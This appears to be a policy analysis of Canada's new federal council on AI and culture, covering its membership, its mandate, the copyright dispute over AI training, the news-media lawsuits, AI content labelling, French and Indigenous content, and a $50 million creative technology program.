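|---|---|---|
| Creators' and industry bodies | Samuel Bischoff | Directors Guild of Canada |
| | Stéphanie Hénault | Association nationale des éditeurs de livres (French-language book publishers) |
| | Samantha Kaine | Independent Media Producers Association of Creative Talent |
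| | Pascale Landry | Compétence Culture (training for Quebec's cultural workforce) |
| | Margaret McGuffin | Music Publishers Canada (trade association) |
| | Brenda O'Farrell | Quebec Community Newspapers Association; also a consortium of local media that serve official-language minorities |
| Companies | Yves Jacquier | Ubisoft La Forge (research arm of a video game company) |
| | Sean Power | Musical AI |
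| Universities and institutes | Jeremy de Beer | University of Ottawa |
| | Amor Provins | Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) |
| | Afsoon Soudi | Creative AI Hub, Toronto Metropolitan University |
| Indigenous data governance | Jonathan Dewar | First Nations Information Governance Centre |

BetaKit reported 14 members but linked to this list of 12. Its reporter may have also counted the two ministers, though the article doesn't explain the number. *Music Publishers CEO, academics appointed to federal council for AI and culture* (Legree, 2026) and the University of Ottawa's *Jeremy de Beer to help Canada navigate the complex impact of AI* both give 12, the number planned in March.

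Half the members spoke at Banff: Bischoff, Hénault, Jacquier, Landry, McGuffin and Power. The ministers had therefore heard their views before appointing them. That probably helped the ministers find people who could work together, but it also favoured organizations that already had the government's attention.

Several members have an interest in how the government settles the copyright dispute. Hénault and McGuffin work for associations whose members could collect licence fees. Power co-founded a company that traces which recordings influenced a piece of AI-generated music, so that developers can pay the owners. A law requiring payment would probably bring the company customers. De Beer holds a research chair in innovation and intellectual property law, and can explain to the others what the current law allows.

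No member comes from a company that builds large general-purpose language models, such as OpenAI, Google or Cohere. Jacquier comes closest, since his lab at Ubisoft develops AI for games, but Ubisoft also owns valuable copyrights. The council also has no member from an actors' union, although people at Banff worried about companies cloning performers' voices without consent. Copyright may not help them, because it protects a recording of a voice but not the voice itself.

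### What the council advises on

In March, the Government of Canada's *Leaders, creators and innovators come together at Canada’s first-ever national summit* (2026) described a council that would advise on protecting cultural industries and helping them grow. By November, the government had a strategy and asked the council's members for continuing advice to "guide implementation" of it in the cultural sector.

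The word "copyright" does not appear in AI for All, so an official could argue that the new wording leaves the law on training AI outside the council's job. Members could reply that the government also asked them to consider the "unique challenges" facing the sector, and that copyright is the most obvious one. The ministers could settle this by putting copyright on the agenda of the next meeting.

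Membership will rotate to bring in new expertise as new questions arise. The government has not announced how long each member will serve. If the council meets only every six months, someone with a one-year term would attend two or three meetings, which is hardly enough to follow a dispute this slow. Longer, staggered terms would let experienced members brief new ones.

### Does training AI require permission?

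Canada's Copyright Act prohibits copying a protected work without the owner's permission unless an exception applies. Training a language model involves copying a vast amount of text. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. The finished model doesn't normally store each book as a readable file, though it can sometimes reproduce passages. Much of the legal argument therefore concerns the copies made during training.

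Developers can argue that those copies are already covered by fair dealing, an exception that allows fair copying for purposes that include research. The Supreme Court of Canada has interpreted "research" broadly to include for-profit work, and has set out factors for judging fairness, such as how much someone copies and whether the result competes with the original. A court could therefore accept some kinds of AI training and reject others. An AI system that finds tumours in X-rays doesn't compete with the medical textbooks used to train it, but one that composes background music may compete with the composers whose songs it learned from.

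The law firm Marks & Clerk considers it unclear whether, and in what circumstances, training AI on protected works infringes copyright. No Canadian court is known to have decided the question.

Google told a federal consultation that existing law already exempts AI training, but that the government should make the exemption explicit. Cohere also wanted the law to make clear that training does not infringe copyright, according to CFJC Today's *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright after Ottawa releases AI strategy* (2026). These requests suggest that neither company was sure a court would agree.

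Creators' groups oppose a broad exception for text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large collections of material. A music industry witness told the heritage committee that AI companies had already scraped nearly every song by a Canadian songwriter, according to University Affairs' *Leaders from the creative industries urge Parliament to act*. The Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, which represents more than 50 organizations, and News Media Canada, a newspaper group, asked the government to rule out such an exception, as Australia's government has already done. Marie-Julie Desrochers, the coalition's executive director, said that a clear statement would help a licensing market develop. This is plausible, because a developer that expects Parliament to make training free has little reason to pay for it now.

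The heritage committee went further and recommended that developers obtain creators' permission before using their works. Michael Geist objects that this could leave Canadian works out of the training data. *AI Without Canada* (Geist, 2026) argues that AI systems represent a country only as well as their data does. *Like Wasps at a Picnic* (Stephens, 2026) defends the committee and compares its critics to wasps.

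Geist's concern applies most strongly to small publishers. If a developer wanted 50,000 Canadian books from 500 publishers, and negotiating with each publisher cost $10,000 in legal work, it would spend $5 million before paying any authors and might decide to do without the books. Participants at Banff often recommended collective licences, under which one organization negotiates for all the publishers. This would avoid most of the legal cost. But if the developer then paid $5 million a year for all the books, each book would earn only $100 a year, shared between author and publisher. Licensing could meet the demand for consent without giving most writers much income.

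Disclosure of training data may be easier to agree on than permission to use it. Creators can't negotiate a fair price, or easily sue, if they don't know whether a company used their work. Both the committee and Geist (2026) want developers to disclose the works they train on, and Geist has proposed an AI Transparency Act that would include this requirement. AI for All contains only general commitments on transparency, including watermarking, and a certification program that Geist describes as voluntary. According to the law firm Cassels, technology companies objected during the consultation that disclosure could reveal sensitive data and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. The Culture Council could suggest a compromise in which developers publish a summary of their sources and let copyright owners check whether a particular work is in the data.

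### The government's review and the lawsuits

The government has been studying copyright and AI for three years. It consulted the public from October 2023 to January 2024 and published the results in February 2025, according to HillNotes' *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It then made only a limited commitment, to examine a "balanced" approach to text and data mining.

In July 2025, Solomon said that the coming strategy would address copyright, according to McCarthy Tétrault, but it did not. When asked about the omission, a parliamentary secretary answered "stay tuned", according to Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'*. Later that June, Miller's spokesperson had no update.

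Miller's position is closer to the creators' than the strategy's silence suggests. In March he said that current law "does and should protect" creators and that "people need to be compensated properly", according to CFJC Today's *Culture minister says ‘serious conversation’ needed about AI systems and news media* (2026). He saw no need to amend the Copyright Act then, but did not rule out later changes. If courts decide that AI training is fair dealing, the law will not guarantee the compensation he wants unless Parliament changes it.

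Miller also didn't answer when a reporter asked whether Canada would oppose a mining exception in trade talks with the United States. Teresa Scassa suggested that Canada may be waiting for larger countries to act, since international agreements shape copyright and an incompatible Canadian rule could be risky. Wolters Kluwer's *Canada’s Changing AI-Copyright Policy Discourse* describes trade as pulling Canada toward American law and Quebec's influence as pulling it toward France and the rest of Europe. It also criticizes the debate for neglecting the public's right to use works, which the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld.

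The heritage committee asked the government for a comprehensive response to its report, according to the House of Commons' *CHPC Committee Meeting*. The usual 120-day limit would have run out in August, but no response appeared to be public by early December.

Canadian courts may be the first to decide whether training AI on copyrighted work is infringement. Late in 2024, a group of news organizations sued OpenAI in Ontario, alleging that it trained ChatGPT on their articles without permission or payment. The plaintiffs include the Globe and Mail, CBC/Radio-Canada and The Canadian Press (which also wrote much of the news coverage of this dispute). OpenAI has since lost an appeal to have the suit dismissed, according to a Toronto Star headline linked by BetaKit. That lets the case continue but doesn't settle the copyright question.

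Even a complete victory might not solve the newspapers' problem, because copyright protects the wording of an article but not its facts. A chatbot could retell the news in new words without necessarily infringing copyright, and a reader who gets the facts that way may never visit the newspaper that paid a reporter to find them. Researchers at McGill University tested four AI systems on 2,267 Canadian news stories. When the systems answered questions about Canadian news from their training data, they gave no source about 82 percent of the time.

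In a separate case in the United States, publishers including the Toronto Star and Condé Nast are suing Cohere for allegedly copying their articles. Paul Deegan, who heads News Media Canada, supports federal help for companies like Cohere but wants them to follow Canadian copyright law. He proposed that the government buy only from suppliers that pledge not to use content without permission. Such a rule could work sooner than a new law, but it would affect only companies that want federal contracts.

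### Labels and human authorship

The heritage committee wanted visible labels on everything made entirely by AI, and a way to distinguish such material from work that people make with AI's help. AI for All promises work on watermarking, and Bill C-34 would require labels for synthetic content on social media, but neither distinguishes between the two kinds of work for books, films and music.

It is hard to decide how much human work is enough. A director who uses AI to remove a microphone from one shot has clearly made a human film. Someone who types a single sentence and publishes the resulting novel has done very little of the writing. Many works fall in between, such as a song with human lyrics and an AI-generated melody. If the label covered any use of AI, it could soon appear on most films, and audiences would then learn little from it.

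Library and Archives Canada, a federal institution, now limits the use of ISBNs (the numbers that identify published books) for books created with AI, according to Global News' *Library and Archives Canada cracking down on AI books amid copyright threats*.

The same question affects who can own a work. Cassels reported that participants in the copyright consultation supported keeping human authorship central. The committee asked the older Advisory Council on AI to determine how much human input an AI-assisted work needs to qualify for copyright. The Culture Council seems better suited to this task because it includes a copyright scholar and people who work with films, books, music and games.

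### French-language and Indigenous content

AI for All promises tools that promote French, and government AI systems that work equally well in both official languages. It also promises support for Indigenous-led AI projects, including language work at Mila.

These promises are in tension with creators' control over their work. A model needs a lot of Quebec writing to learn Quebec French, and if publishers there refuse permission, it may learn mostly from texts written in France. Hénault can tell the council what terms French-language publishers would accept. O'Farrell's consortium adds the concerns of official-language minorities, whose local newspapers may be too small to negotiate with a large AI company alone.

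Copyright can even give outsiders control over recordings of an Indigenous community's stories. If a university recorded an elder telling traditional stories in 1985, it may own the copyright in the recording, while the stories may be too old for protection. The university could then license the recording to an AI company without the community's consent. Dewar's organization promotes First Nations' ownership and control of data about their people, which would give the community a say regardless of who holds the copyright.

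One speaker at Banff described a community that keeps its AI system in a closed environment and sets the rules itself. Other participants saw such projects as a model for the wider cultural sector. The official list includes no Inuit or Métis organization, so Dewar's seat cannot represent all Indigenous interests.

### The $50 million Creative Technology Program

The main new arts funding in AI for All is a $50 million Creative Technology Program, meant to help creators use AI "on their own terms". ISED did not specify in June who could apply or what costs the program would cover. If grants averaged $50,000, the program would fund about 1,000 projects, before administrative costs.

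The phrase "on their own terms" leaves open the hardest choice, which is whether to fund uses of AI that replace workers. A small animation studio might use a grant to finish a film it could not otherwise afford, or to replace two of its five illustrators. The heritage committee wanted cultural funding to support human jobs, so it would presumably welcome only the first use. The Culture Council could recommend that applicants explain how AI will change their employees' work.

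The council could also recommend that grants pay only for AI tools trained on work used with permission. That would reward companies that license their data and reassure artists who do not want to benefit from someone else's unpaid work, but creators might have to use weaker or more expensive software. Power's company could gain from the rule, so he should disclose that interest if the council discusses it.

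### How it compares with the National Council

| | National Council | Culture Council |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Prime minister | Miller and Solomon |
| Subject | AI for All as a whole, plus safety, democracy and prosperity | AI for All in the cultural sector |
| Members | 13 | 12 |
| Labour organization | None | Directors Guild of Canada |
| Indigenous organization | None | First Nations Information Governance Centre |
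| Known meetings by early December | None | First meeting on 19 November |

The Directors Guild negotiates working conditions for directors and other film and television workers, so Bischoff's presence gives labour a seat, but not one that represents the nurses, drivers or office workers whom AI may also affect. The membership partly resembles what AI by All asked for on the National Council, since it includes people from labour, Indigenous and community media organizations, but it covers only culture. It is also unclear whether members represent their organizations, because the ministers chose them for their "expertise and experience".

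No public document establishes a formal link between the two councils, and they share no members. The Culture Council reports to Miller and Solomon, so its advice would normally reach Carney through them. The councils do have informal connections. Solomon leads the strategy both councils advise on, and the government has asked Mila, which National Council member Valérie Pisano runs, to help develop a cultural data strategy for AI.

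Because the two councils have no formal link, they could give the government conflicting advice about Cohere. The Culture Council might endorse Deegan's proposal that the government buy AI only from companies that pledge to get permission for the works they train on, while the National Council might recommend more federal contracts for Cohere as a national champion. If Cohere refused to make the pledge, the government could not follow both recommendations. If the councils met before either gave its advice, McGuffin could explain what musicians lose without licences, and Jordan Jacobs, whose firm invested in Cohere, could explain what licences would cost the company.
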